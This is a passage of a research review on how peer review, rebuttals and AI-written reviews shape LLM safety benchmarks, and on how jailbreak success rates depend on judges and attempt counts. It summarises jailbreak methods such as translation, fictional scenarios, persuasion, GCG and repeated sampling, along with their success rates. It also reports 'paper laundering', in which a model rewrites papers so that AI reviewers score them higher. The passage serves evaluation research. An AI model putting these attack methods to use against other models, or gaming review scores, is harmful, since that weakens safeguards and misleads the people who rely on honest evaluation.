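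JailbreakBench became a better measure between its preprint and its publication, but it is unknown how much of this was due to reviewers. Some of the changes have other plausible explanations. Chao and colleagues called the first release a "version 0" and said they planned to add more judges. They also mentioned testing defences more rigorously, including for excessive caution, which the harmless requests test. The new judge was not available in March because Meta only released Llama 3 in April 2024.

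Some of the revisions may predate the NeurIPS reviews. Chao and colleagues also presented JailbreakBench at an ICML workshop in July 2024, and the abstract for that version, unlike that of the first preprint, mentions that some of the 100 requests came from earlier work. Workshop reviewers or other researchers could have prompted those revisions.

The published version kept the same four target models, even though reviewers could easily have asked for newer ones. Either nobody insisted on them, or the researchers preferred to keep results comparable with the first release.

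### SORRY-Bench: more models and a check for overlap

SORRY-Bench changed less, partly because its first preprint had already dealt with many questions of validity. Xie and colleagues sorted the requests in ten earlier datasets by topic and found that some topics appeared far more often than others. Requests about fraud, for example, were about three times as common as requests about self-harm. A model that handled fraud well and self-harm badly could still score well overall. They wrote or collected ten requests for each of 45 topics so that every topic counted equally.

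They also defined the judge's criteria. An answer counts as harmful if it gives substantial help with the unsafe request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning. An answer that begins with "Sure" but contains nothing useful counts as a refusal.

The human labels cover cases especially likely to confuse a judge. Half of the 7,200 labelled responses were to the original requests, and the rest were to reworded versions, including translations, coded text and attempts at persuasion. Some models only repeated a translated request, and others produced a list that looked helpful but was useless. The researchers used 2,700 of the labels to train judges and 4,500 to test them. Some fine-tuned small models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as well as GPT-4 or better. All of this was in the June 2024 preprint, so conference reviewers did not have to ask for it.

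In the revised version, Xie and colleagues tested over 50 models instead of over 40. The wider coverage seems to have changed none of the main conclusions. Both versions report that Claude-2 and Gemini-1.5 refused most often and that the Mistral models complied much more. The extra results help anyone choosing among the added models, but they provide little evidence about whether the benchmark measures safety well.

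The revised version has one fewer topic and omits the ten requests in it. It also describes more fully how the researchers settled on the topics. Four researchers went through every request that did not fit and repeated the process until they all agreed that the list needed no more changes. The reason for dropping the topic is unknown. Its removal would improve validity if it did not belong, but would make the test narrower if it was merely hard to judge.

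The most interesting addition is a check for overlap with earlier datasets. Xie and colleagues found that 26 of the 440 requests, or 5.9%, were identical to ones in the datasets they drew on. They also measured how many words the requests shared with earlier ones, and concluded that a substantial proportion of the requests were new or heavily altered. The check would be a good answer to a reviewer who complained about overlap with earlier work, one of the most common novelty complaints at ICLR, but it is unknown whether any reviewer made that complaint.

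The check supports a claim of originality but doesn't establish validity, since a new request can still be a poor test of safety. Keeping more of the old requests would have made it easier to compare results with earlier benchmarks. If reviewers put a lot of weight on novelty, authors may rewrite requests that already worked well.

### What the comparisons leave open

JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench are too few to establish a pattern, and both were successful papers. Several other well-known safety benchmarks went through the same conferences, including OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and AgentHarm, which tests AI agents on harmful tasks. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a third and argues that jailbreak papers often exaggerate their success. It is unknown what review changed in these three, and they may not resemble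 the first two.

Resubmission makes it harder to trace how reviewers changed a benchmark. The ICLR 2026 record for *BiasFreeBench*, a benchmark for methods that reduce bias in language models' responses, marks the paper as a resubmission. A resubmitted paper may already contain changes that reviewers at another conference requested. If that conference does not publish its reviews of rejected papers, an outsider would see a carefully checked initial version at the new conference and could wrongly conclude that review had contributed nothing.

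The comparisons are evidence against the simple account that authors build narrow tests and reviewers make them either better or worse. Xie and colleagues checked their judge thoroughly before publication, and Chao and colleagues announced several improvements in advance. Reviewers may still have affected which planned improvements were ready in time. They may also have prevented some weak benchmarks from appearing, but comparing published papers would not reveal that.

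### Reviews written by AI

Reviewers may make more similar requests as they delegate more of their reviewing to language models. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) examined all 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers at ICLR 2026. Detection software had classified 15,899 of them, or 21%, as entirely AI-generated. ICLR allows reviewers to use language models, although other conferences are stricter.

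ICML tried to enforce a stricter rule in 2026. Under one of its two policies, reviewers agreed not to use language models at all. The organisers hid watermarks in the PDFs to detect model use, and flagged about 1% of all reviews as violations. They then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, without completing the usual review. Baumann and colleagues consider such a policy impossible to enforce. The watermarks evidently caught some violations, but a reviewer could have avoided them, so 1% is probably an underestimate. The rejections were penalties for how people had reviewed, not judgements of the rejected work, so a sound safety benchmark could have been among them.

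Baumann and colleagues measured how alike reviews were by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, then calculating the cosine similarity between pairs. This score is higher when two texts discuss similar things in similar language. At ICLR 2026, AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. The gap is 0.29 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. It grew to 0.35 when the researchers looked only at weaknesses and questions, so it did not come just from standard phrases in the summaries.

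The gap was much larger when the researchers had AI agents write new reviews of 60 of the papers. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811 when written by humans and 0.882 when written by AI. Across different papers, reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were 37% more alike than human reviews, and reviews by Anthropic's Claude were 18% more alike. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers. No phrase of this sort appeared in even 1% of the human reviews.

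The results from the real conference are a better guide to what authors experienced than those from the experiment, because the experiment used the same agents to review every paper. Real reviewers use different models and instructions, and may edit the output. Both companies have also released newer models since then, which may write more varied reviews.

Suppose a safety benchmark has a subtle fault, such as a judge that fails on answers in Tamil, and each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing it. If four reviewers read the paper independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If all four rely on an AI system that produces the same comments each time, the chance stays at 30%. Real cases will fall in between, but additional reviewers help less as their comments become more alike.

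If AI reviewers regularly asked for more baselines and target models, authors would also learn to add them before submission, and benchmarks would become more alike. An AI reviewer might ask a generic question about an unusual measure's sensitivity when the paper needed a specialist to ask whether the measure tracked real misuse. This is an inference, because Baumann and colleagues did not study safety benchmarks separately or track how authors changed their papers.

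Uniform feedback could help if it addressed the right problems. An AI system that always checked for duplicate requests, or always compared a judge's decisions with human labels, would catch faults that busy reviewers miss. Some support for this comes from the AAAI conference, which gave authors AI-generated reviews alongside human ones in 2026. Baumann and colleagues report that participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor problems and to contain technical errors.

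AI reviewers also score papers differently from people. In the experiment, GPT-5.1 gave an average rating of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while the human average was 4.3. AI ratings correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human ratings.

At the real conference, human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores did. Among 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review, an accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. This does not prove that the human reviewers were right, because area chairs saw both kinds of review and may have given less weight to those that looked machine-written.

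A more serious problem is that authors can raise their scores from AI reviewers without improving their work. Baumann and colleagues used a single prompt to have a language model rewrite each paper, given its source text and an AI review of it. Nobody checked the rewrites, and AI reviewers rated them 0.45 points higher on average. The researchers call this "paper laundering" and note that it breaks no current conference rule, since authors may use AI to improve their writing.

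The rewritten papers were also 6.5% more similar to one another than the originals. Rewriting a benchmark paper this way takes far less effort than labelling several thousand responses by hand, and it might raise the score more if the reviewer is a language model. Baumann and colleagues measured the effect only on AI reviewers, so it is unclear whether human reviewers would also give higher scores.

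## What can be added during a rebuttal

Authors have far less time to answer reviews than they had to build the benchmark. At NeurIPS in 2026 they had about twelve days, and ICLR's discussion period lasts about two weeks. Work that takes longer has to wait for the camera-ready version, which is not reviewed again, or for a submission elsewhere. Nobody appears to have counted what safety benchmark authors add during rebuttals, so the effect on benchmarks is inferred here from how long different kinds of work take and from records of machine-learning papers in general.

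### What fits into two weeks

Suppose a benchmark has 100 harmful requests and ten attacks, and a reviewer asks for five more target models. The team would have to collect 100 × 10 × 5 = 5,000 new responses. If the team has already stored the attack prompts, collecting the responses mostly takes computing time. Scoring them would take about two minutes at the speed of SORRY-Bench's automated judge.

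People are much slower. If three people each spend 30 seconds reading every response, they need about 42 hours each. They could just about finish in twelve days if they started at once and had little else to do, but many authors are also reviewing papers in the same weeks.

A cheaper option is to have people check a sample. Three people can label 300 responses in 7.5 hours of combined work. If *p* is the share of responses on which the judge agrees with them and *n* is the number of responses, the usual 95% margin of error is:

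margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 90% agreement on 300 responses, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. But the sample has only 30 responses per attack, so the margin for any one attack is about 11 points. A quick check can show that a judge is poor overall, but it may miss that the judge does somewhat worse on a particular attack.

Other requests take too long however hard the authors work:

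| Possible addition | Main work involved | Fits into two weeks? |
|---|---|---|
| Five more target models, scored by an automated judge | Collecting responses, then minutes of scoring | Yes |
| Human labels for 300 responses | 7.5 hours of reading | Yes |
| Human labels for all 5,000 responses | 125 hours of reading | Only if the readers are ready to start |
| Labels from chemists or other specialists | Finding, briefing and paying them before they read anything | Rarely |
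| A new definition of a harm | New labelling rules, perhaps new requests, and new scores for every model | Rarely |
| A three-month study of whether the answers help people do harm | Ethics approval, recruitment and three months of observation | No |

A reviewer might argue, for instance, that a phishing email should count as harmful only if it would fool someone. If the authors adopted that definition, they would have to rescore the original models as well as score the new ones. At NeurIPS they would also risk breaking the rule against changing data in ways that invalidate the reviews.

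The short window therefore favours wider coverage over better measurement, although a small human check is still possible. It limits only what authors can add after submission. Xie and colleagues, for example, had collected their human labels before SORRY-Bench's first preprint. Authors who skipped that work can do it after a rejection, but they then have to go through another review cycle.

### How often scores change

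Authors have good reason to add whatever they can, because scores seldom fall during a rebuttal and often rise. Kargaran and colleagues compared the scores of ICLR reviews before and after it:

| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews whose score rose | 17% | 23% |
| Reviews whose score fell | 1% | 1% |
| Reviews whose score stayed the same | 81% | 75% |
| Average rating, before and after | 4.86, then 5.14 | 4.78, then 5.15 |
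| Acceptance rate for papers whose average rose | 57.6% | 55.7% |
| Acceptance rate for papers whose average stayed the same | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The most common change was from 5 to 6, which moves a review from just below the acceptance threshold to just above it. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that 30% of ratings rose in 2025, a higher figure because it leaves out withdrawn papers.

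A conference accepts a limited number of papers, so a higher score helps only if it moves a paper past others. Kargaran and colleagues ranked the papers by average score before and after the rebuttal. ICLR accepted roughly 30% of papers, and nearly 20% of those ranked in the top 30% before the rebuttal were no longer there afterwards. Area chairs also consider things other than scores, so a change in ranking may not change the decision. The effect seems to have been smaller at ACL 2018, a language-processing conference. Reviewers there changed 13% of scores, but this probably affected the acceptance of only 6.6% of papers, according to figures cited in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023).

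The reviewer with the lowest score matters most. Arbuzov and colleagues looked at papers that one reviewer scored at least two points below every other reviewer, while the other scores were close together. About three in ten of the papers that stayed in the process fit this pattern, and the lowest-scoring reviewer raised the score on half of them. ICLR accepted 53% of the papers whose score was raised this way and 19% of those where that reviewer didn't raise it. If the most negative reviewer of a safety benchmark wants three more attacks, the authors will probably run them, even if the other reviewers care more about the judge.

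One reviewer may have even more influence at ICLR 2027. By early November 2026, papers had an average of 3.09 reviews, scored on a four-level scale, so many had identical average scores. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, 21% of papers had an average score exactly at the acceptance line. If one of three reviewers raised their score for a paper on that line by one level, it would move ahead of every paper tied with it.

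### Whether new experiments raise the scores

Kargaran and colleagues had a language model label the strategies in authors' replies, then tested which strategies best predicted a change in score. Scores were more likely to rise after replies with "evidence-backed clarification" and more likely to stay the same after vague defences. For predicting an increase, evidence-backed replies had a coefficient of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across ten runs. The reviewer's own initial rating (−1.01) and the other reviewers' average rating (0.55), neither of which authors could control, were much stronger predictors. The negative coefficient means that low scores were more likely to rise.

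This does not show that added experiments caused the increases. "Evidence-backed" covers more than new experiments, and simply agreeing or disagreeing with the reviewer had a coefficient of 0.19, almost as high. Authors with strong papers may also find it easier to produce evidence, because they have more computing power or had already run the missing test. A reviewer open to persuasion may ask follow-up questions that draw out more evidence. Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement* that a rebuttal's effect is hard to measure, because score changes also reflect the initial scores, the reviewers' confidence and the course of the discussion.

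Reviewers sometimes change their scores without any input from the authors. At ICLR 2022, they revised 2.82% of the 3,089 reviews to which authors had not replied, according to *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023). That is far below 17% or 23%, but it is a poor baseline because authors who do not reply have often given up on a weak paper. Kargaran and colleagues found that many changes, mostly increases, came within an hour of the reviews' release. Few teams could have run a new experiment by then. Reviewers can see one another's scores at that point and may have moved their own closer to the others.

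Arbuzov and colleagues tested how much of the reshuffling could come from reviewers moving closer together. They simulated a conference by starting with the first-round scores and applying to each one the change seen in a real review with a similar score and a similar distance from the other reviewers. These changes contained no new information about any particular paper, but they still replaced 19% of the top 32% of papers in the 2024 simulation and 21% in 2025, compared with 23% and 26% in the real rankings. Most of the displacement could therefore have happened even if authors' replies had told reviewers nothing useful.

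In the same simulation, the changes made the selection worse, lowering the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% from 61.3% to 57.7% for 2025. The top 32% here means the best papers by the quality that many independent reviewers would agree on, which for a safety benchmark may differ from validity. The simulation shows that the displacement figure proves little, but it doesn't show that rebuttals are useless, because it deliberately leaves out their ability to correct a reviewer's mistake.

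In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. This is some evidence that rebuttals and discussion revealed little about the papers' merits, since learning a lot about them should have brought the committees' scores closer together.

The reply itself probably has a small but real effect for some papers. In *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019), Gao, Eger and colleagues analysed more than 1,200 author responses from ACL 2018 and found a marginal but statistically significant influence on final scores, especially for borderline papers. Their data may be unrepresentative, since 69% of authors did not agree to share their responses. A stronger test, which none of these studies ran, would be to pick papers at random, tell their authors that reviewers will not consider new experiments, and compare the outcomes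 with those of the other papers.

### Unnecessary, late and missing experiments

Many authors think some of this work is unnecessary. Rao and colleagues asked authors whether open reviewing, compared with closed reviewing, compelled them to do "additional, unnecessary analyses or experiments" during the discussion. About 33% agreed, 29% disagreed, and the rest were neutral. Answers did not clearly vary with career stage.

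The organisers of ICLR 2025 sent the survey to that year's authors, reviewers and organisers, and it ran from 26 August to 7 September 2025. About 83% of the 2,385 respondents worked in academia, and 79% had recently been both authors and reviewers. People who avoid ICLR because of its openness were less likely to receive the survey. The question also covered only the difference between open and closed reviewing, so an author who thought that every conference demanded pointless experiments could reasonably have disagreed.

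The free-text answers suggest a different cause. Of the 494 people who added comments, 36 mentioned the design of ICLR's discussion period, which lets both sides post as many replies as they like. They generally blamed the repeated rounds for the extra work, and many suggested a single round instead. Only one respondent mentioned stress from members of the public asking for many experiments.

A request can also come too late for the authors to answer. In *Position*, Zhong (2026) describes being one of four reviewers of a paper at a leading machine-learning conference that he does not name. The two negative reviewers had only acknowledged the authors' rebuttal. When the area chair asked for a consensus after the deadline, they explained that the paper lacked certain experiments, including a comparison with a combination of two earlier methods. Zhong thought the comparison worthwhile but objected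 that nobody had clearly asked for it while the authors could still respond. The reviewers' discussion contributed to the area chair's decision, though Zhong does not say what the decision was. One reviewer's account cannot show how common the problem is.

Authors who expect late objections of this kind have a reason to run extra comparisons in advance. For a safety benchmark, that could mean testing every well-known attack in case someone later objects that one was left out.

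New experiments can also hurt a paper. In another of Zhong's cases, authors added results during the rebuttal and described them as favourable. He noticed that the gain was small, came at a higher cost and appeared only on the task they had trained the system for. The area chair rejected the paper, citing concerns from the discussion. A different reviewer might have accepted the authors' description, especially with only a few days to read the results.

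Authors who run out of time can promise to add an experiment later. In *Commitment Checklist* (2026), Chen and Gurevych used language models to compare such promises with the final papers from ICLR 2025 and EMNLP 2024. Authors had not kept about 25% of the promises, and missing experiments were among the most common failures. A promise to validate a benchmark's judge with human readers may help to get the paper accepted even if the validation never appears.

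### The disrupted discussion at ICLR 2026

The data leak at ICLR 2026 was close to a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for reasons unrelated to the question being studied. ICLR learned of the leak on 27 November 2025. People might have been exploiting the flaw since 11 November, around the start of the discussion, so the organisers restored every review to its pre-discussion state and brought in new area chairs.

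The reset removed the revised scores but not the authors' replies, so decisions from that year show what happens when area chairs lose those scores, not what happens without a rebuttal. Authors had already had about two weeks to respond, and the new area chairs could read everything authors and reviewers had written in the comments. If a reviewer had written that new results settled a concern, the comment was still there even though the higher score was gone. ICLR also asked the new area chairs to infer how each discussion would have ended.

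ICLR's organisers reported, without giving figures, that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years, and took this as a sign that their approach had worked. The overall acceptance rate fell from 32% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, according to ICLR (2026). But submissions grew by 68% over the same period, and the organisers began rejecting papers with invented references, so the fall cannot be attributed to the lost scores.

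Comparing the average scores of accepted papers does not help either. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Statistics* (2026) gives 6.43 for 2025 and 5.39 for 2026, but the rating scale changed between the two years and the 2026 scores were reset.

Comparing rankings would avoid the difference in scales. Arbuzov and colleagues selected the papers with the highest first-round averages, taking as many as ICLR eventually accepted, and checked what share of them got in. It was 79% in 2023 and 75% in both 2024 and 2025. A similar share for 2026 would suggest that area chairs departed from the first-round ranking about as often without revised scores as with them. A much higher share would suggest that the revised scores had mattered. Even then, the comparison would not separate the effect of new experiments from that of clearer explanations or a new area chair.

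### Reviewing without one short window

Conferences could reduce the pressure by accepting less new material. Authors at CoRL, the Conference on Robot Learning, get one page for their rebuttal and cannot include outside links or revise the paper. Under CoRL's *Instruction for Rebuttal* (2025), they may also ignore some kinds of reviewer request, and area chairs must not hold this against them. CoRL's *New this year* (2026) kept the one-page limit and added a compulsory template. These rules save authors work but do little for evidence that is slow to gather, because one page has room for a table of new scores but hardly for the methods and results of a study with human participants.

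Language-processing conferences such as EMNLP use ACL Rolling Review, a shared service that takes papers several times a year. A team that needs three months to recruit specialists can skip a cycle and resubmit with the results. This could affect many safety datasets, since language-processing conferences published nearly half of those that Röttger and colleagues reviewed. But each cycle has deadlines, and a team aiming for a particular conference cannot wait indefinitely.

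Staggered cycles also limit the damage when something goes wrong. ACL Rolling Review said in its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) that the leak affected its reviewing very little compared with ICLR's, because its own reviewers had already finished nearly all their reviews.

TMLR, the year-round journal behind the NeurIPS reproducibility track, can wait for a human study and send it to the reviewer who asked for it. An author who resubmits to another conference usually gets new reviewers, who may want something else. But the target models get older during the wait. It is also unclear whether authors would use the extra time to measure better, because nobody appears to have compared safety benchmarks from TMLR with those from conferences.

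The Alignment Journal, a new journal for research on how to make AI systems act as people intend, is trying to match the speed of a conference without an annual deadline. Its founders argue that deadlines make people work faster but can make reviews sloppy. They plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, with a nominal deadline of four weeks and a bonus for finishing early.

Their experience suggests that the reply stage may be the hard part. When they tried paying reviewers for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, the first reports arrived promptly but responses after the conference were slow. The conference deadline may have helped with the first reports, and the payments did not depend on how quickly reviewers responded afterward. If a reviewer asks for a long human study and then takes months to read it, much of the benefit of rolling submission would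 be lost.

The Alignment Journal will not help most safety benchmarks. It planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, but its announced policy is to decline "benchmark and dataset papers" without review. It is meant for claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. A general argument about when automated judges fail might qualify, with a benchmark as supporting evidence. A team with a new set of harmful requests and a careful human study would have to submit to TMLR, a rolling-review cycle or the next conference.

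## Why papers keep the same prompts, models and success rate

A team with a new jailbreak has to show that it works better than earlier ones. The team finds that earlier papers report attack success rates on a set of harmful requests called AdvBench, so it runs its own attack on the same requests. The next team then finds one more paper that used AdvBench. Each team needs a number it can compare with earlier results, whether or not it thinks AdvBench is a good test, and reviewers who complain about missing baselines add to that need.

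*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 37 jailbreak papers that were highly cited or published at leading conferences. At least 23 used AdvBench, and at least 16 judged success by checking for refusal phrases. Huang and colleagues suspect that new studies copy this set-up because earlier ones used it and researchers want to compare results. They call this speculation, and they did not ask the papers' authors or look at peer reviews. Convenience may also explain some of the reuse, since AdvBench is short, free and easy to download.

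### How AdvBench spread

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built AdvBench to test one new attack, known as GCG. Later papers reuse one part of it, a list of instructions to do something harmful. The paper says the list has 500 instructions, but *SEMA* (2026) points out that the released file contains 520. Zou and colleagues did not run every experiment on the full list. One experiment used 100 instructions, another used 25 to build the attack and 100 to test it, and a third used 388.

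They counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction, and they warned that deciding this might take human judgement. Many later papers use a quicker rule, also from their work, in which software searches the response for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none.

Other researchers have since found faults in the list. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) notes that only AdvBench's creators decided what was harmful, and that they reported no measure of agreement between raters. Souly and colleagues say a language model generated the requests, while *Refusal Evaluation* says people selected them by hand.

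A 50-request subset is now also common. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) used it to test attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and the newer Qwen3. The subset comes from the 2023 paper that introduced PAIR, which chose it to remove duplicates and near-duplicates, but it still includes three requests about hacking government databases, three about making explosives and four about writing fake news. Each request is worth two percentage points, so these three subjects account for 20 of the 100 possible points.

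The reuse continued throughout 2026. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which proposes a defence, tests it on all 520 AdvBench requests and three other datasets. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), from November, uses the 50-request subset for its main comparisons and calls it "a natural benchmark for direct comparison" with existing methods. It also tests on 80 requests from HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark, to see whether its conclusions hold there. These few examples cannot show whether AdvBench is becoming more or less common.

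### What comparability is worth

Reusing prompts lets researchers compare attacks without differences in the prompts affecting the results. If one attack succeeds on 70% of one set of requests and another succeeds on 50% of a different set, the second set may simply have been harder. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (2026) gives this as its reason for choosing AdvBench.

The same argument applies to old models. Anyone can keep a copy of Llama 2 or Vicuna, so a team in 2026 can attack the same systems that Zou and colleagues attacked in 2023. Commercial models are harder to reuse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) leaves them out because companies update or withdraw them without notice and sending them harmful requests often led to account suspensions. But researchers may learn little from results on old models about the systems people use now.

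Comparability can also conflict with good testing. *SEMA* trained its attack on a random 80% of AdvBench and kept 20% for testing, but unless marked otherwise, its tables report results on the full set "for parity with baselines". The attack had therefore trained on about 416 of the 520 test requests. A score on the other 104 would better measure how the attack handles new requests, but would be harder to compare with earlier papers. *SEMA* also tested the attack on HarmBench, which reduces the problem.

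Two results are comparable only if they share the judge and the number of attempts as well as the prompts. Huang and colleagues found that even papers that used a language model as the judge chose different models, including Vicuna-13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A results table can therefore list success rates for ten attacks on the same 50 requests, each measured in a different way.

### How the number of attempts changes the rate

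Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers can meaningfully compare two success rates if both validly measure the same kind of quantity. They draw a parallel with medical trials. Nobody would call a new treatment better because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old treatment's three-year rate, and adding patients would not fix that comparison.

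Jailbreak papers can make the same mistake when they allow different numbers of attempts. The formula given earlier for the attack success rate counted one response to each of N requests. If an attack gets at most K attempts at each request, and yᵢₜ is the target model's response to request xᵢ on attempt t, a common definition with the same judge J is:

ASR(J, K) = (1/N) × Σ 1[J(xᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one t ≤ K]

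The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The rate is the share of requests that succeed at least once, so a request that succeeds once in 90 attempts counts as much as one that succeeds every time.

If each attempt is independent and has the same probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success is:

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

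If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% in 90 attempts and about 98% in 400. An author could therefore make a very weak attack look strong just by trying more often.

Real requests vary in difficulty, so the formula can give the wrong rate. If half of the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 2% of the time, the average is still 1% per attempt, but about 42% of requests succeed within 90 attempts, rather than the 60% the formula gives. Attacks that revise their prompts after each failure also break the assumption that attempts are independent. The formula illustrates how extra attempts raise a success rate, but it cannot convert a published 90-attempt rate into a one-attempt rate.

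Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison of this kind in a well-known paper on the Generation Exploitation attack. The paper reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG against a version of Llama 2. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses per request and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, while GCG got a single final response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but these two success rates are not enough to show that.

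Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how well a model resists the same request repeated without changes. Another study had compared 17 jailbreaks, which got about 50 attempts each, with unmodified requests, which got only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 160 unmodified requests, 50 times each, with a setting that makes responses more random, and got a success rate of 83%. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%, but the two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is approximate. Some of the requests were also harmless, such as one asking how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which makes a high success rate less alarming.

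Giving every attack the same number of attempts would not be enough for every comparison. Nguyen and colleagues note that equal numbers of responses can require very different amounts of computing. GCG, for example, runs hundreds of optimisation steps before it produces its final prompt. An attacker with limited money may care more about total cost than about the number of responses. A paper therefore has to specify the kind of attacker it assumes and, ideally, report success at several budgets.

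### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much these choices matter. They ran eight attacks with the 50 AdvBench requests against small versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, which gave 150 results per attack. They then judged success in three ways. They used keyword matching to find refusal phrases, scored the risk of each response with a classifier that other researchers had trained on human preferences, and had the language model Qwen3-30B rate responses using the instructions from StrongREJECT, the benchmark by Souly and colleagues. Those instructions ask whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

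| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Fictional scenarios (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

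The translation attack ranked first under keyword matching and last under Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna that a scoring model had selected and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. Keyword matching had measured whether the model avoided certain phrases, which is a poor measure of harm.

Qwen3-30B found far more successes than the trained classifier for fictional scenarios and persuasion, and far fewer for translation, so the two judges did not differ only in strictness. Without independent human labels, nobody can say which judge was right in each case. The judges also did not always score the same response. Keyword matching counted a success if any response lacked a refusal phrase, while the classifier scored only the response that the separate scoring model had picked.

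The strong result for persuasion is also open to doubt because Qwen3-30B wrote the prompts for that attack and then judged the responses. It also guided PAIR's search. Souly and colleagues checked their scoring instructions against human ratings, but they used other models as judges, so those checks do not show that Qwen3-30B applies the instructions accurately.

In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues changed the number of attempts allowed per request for two attacks on Vicuna. Originally, fictional scenarios succeeded on 32% of requests with one attempt each, and an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both could use at most five attempts, the ranking reversed, with fictional scenarios succeeding on 66% of requests and rewriting on 16%.

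This comparison is confounded because the rewriting attack went from five separate searches to one, which gave it fewer starting points as well as fewer attempts. The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the settings, but it cannot show how much of the reversal came from the number of responses alone.

The researchers also sent Llama 2 each unmodified request 100 times. With one response per request, none succeeded under any judge. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B. One author read the responses informally and estimated about 42%. Repetition therefore seems to produce some harmful responses without any attack, as well as many incoherent ones that contain no refusal phrase.

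All these results come from 50 requests and three small models, and the researchers did not repeat the full experiment or claim statistical significance. The margin of error for a rate near 50% is about 14 percentage points, which could account for small differences between attacks but not for a drop from 96.0% to 2.7%.

### Why judges disagree

A judge can distort a comparison even if it is equally accurate on both models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful responses to half of the prompts, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It misses 10% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, while for the second model it misses 24% and wrongly flags 16%. The measured success rates are therefore 60% and 46%, although the models are equally safe.

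Chouldechova and colleagues say that standardising an experiment is not enough, because even if every paper used the same judge, its errors could still favour one model or attack. They cite an earlier study in which two common judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Tests against human labels suggest that a judge's accuracy varies with the material, as do JailbreakBench's first results. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared several judges with human labels in two sets of results. HarmBench's judge matched the human labels on 82% of responses in one set and 90% in the other, while another judge, ShieldLM, matched them on 69% and 79%.

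Some rankings change little when the judge changes. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared a keyword judge with a language-model judge on 38,947 responses from 79 models. The keyword judge counted more successes, but the two judges ranked the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would be identical order). Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that Vicuna was the most vulnerable of their three models under every judge.

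Rankings of attacks seem to hold up less well. Huang and colleagues found that keyword matching ranked the attacks that need no access to a model's internals in almost the reverse order of their own judging method. This is probably because attacks change the form of the responses. Translation produces translated requests and fictional scenarios produce stories, so a judge that handles one kind badly will consistently misrank that attack. These errors may partly cancel out when researchers run the same attacks on many models.

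But changing the judge can also change the order of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which one judge found Claude 3.5 Sonnet more vulnerable than Claude Haiku (40% to 24%) and another found it less vulnerable (36% to 64%). Even with a high correlation across 79 models, neighbouring models can swap places. Two judges can also agree on an order because they share the same errors.

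### StrongREJECT and what followed

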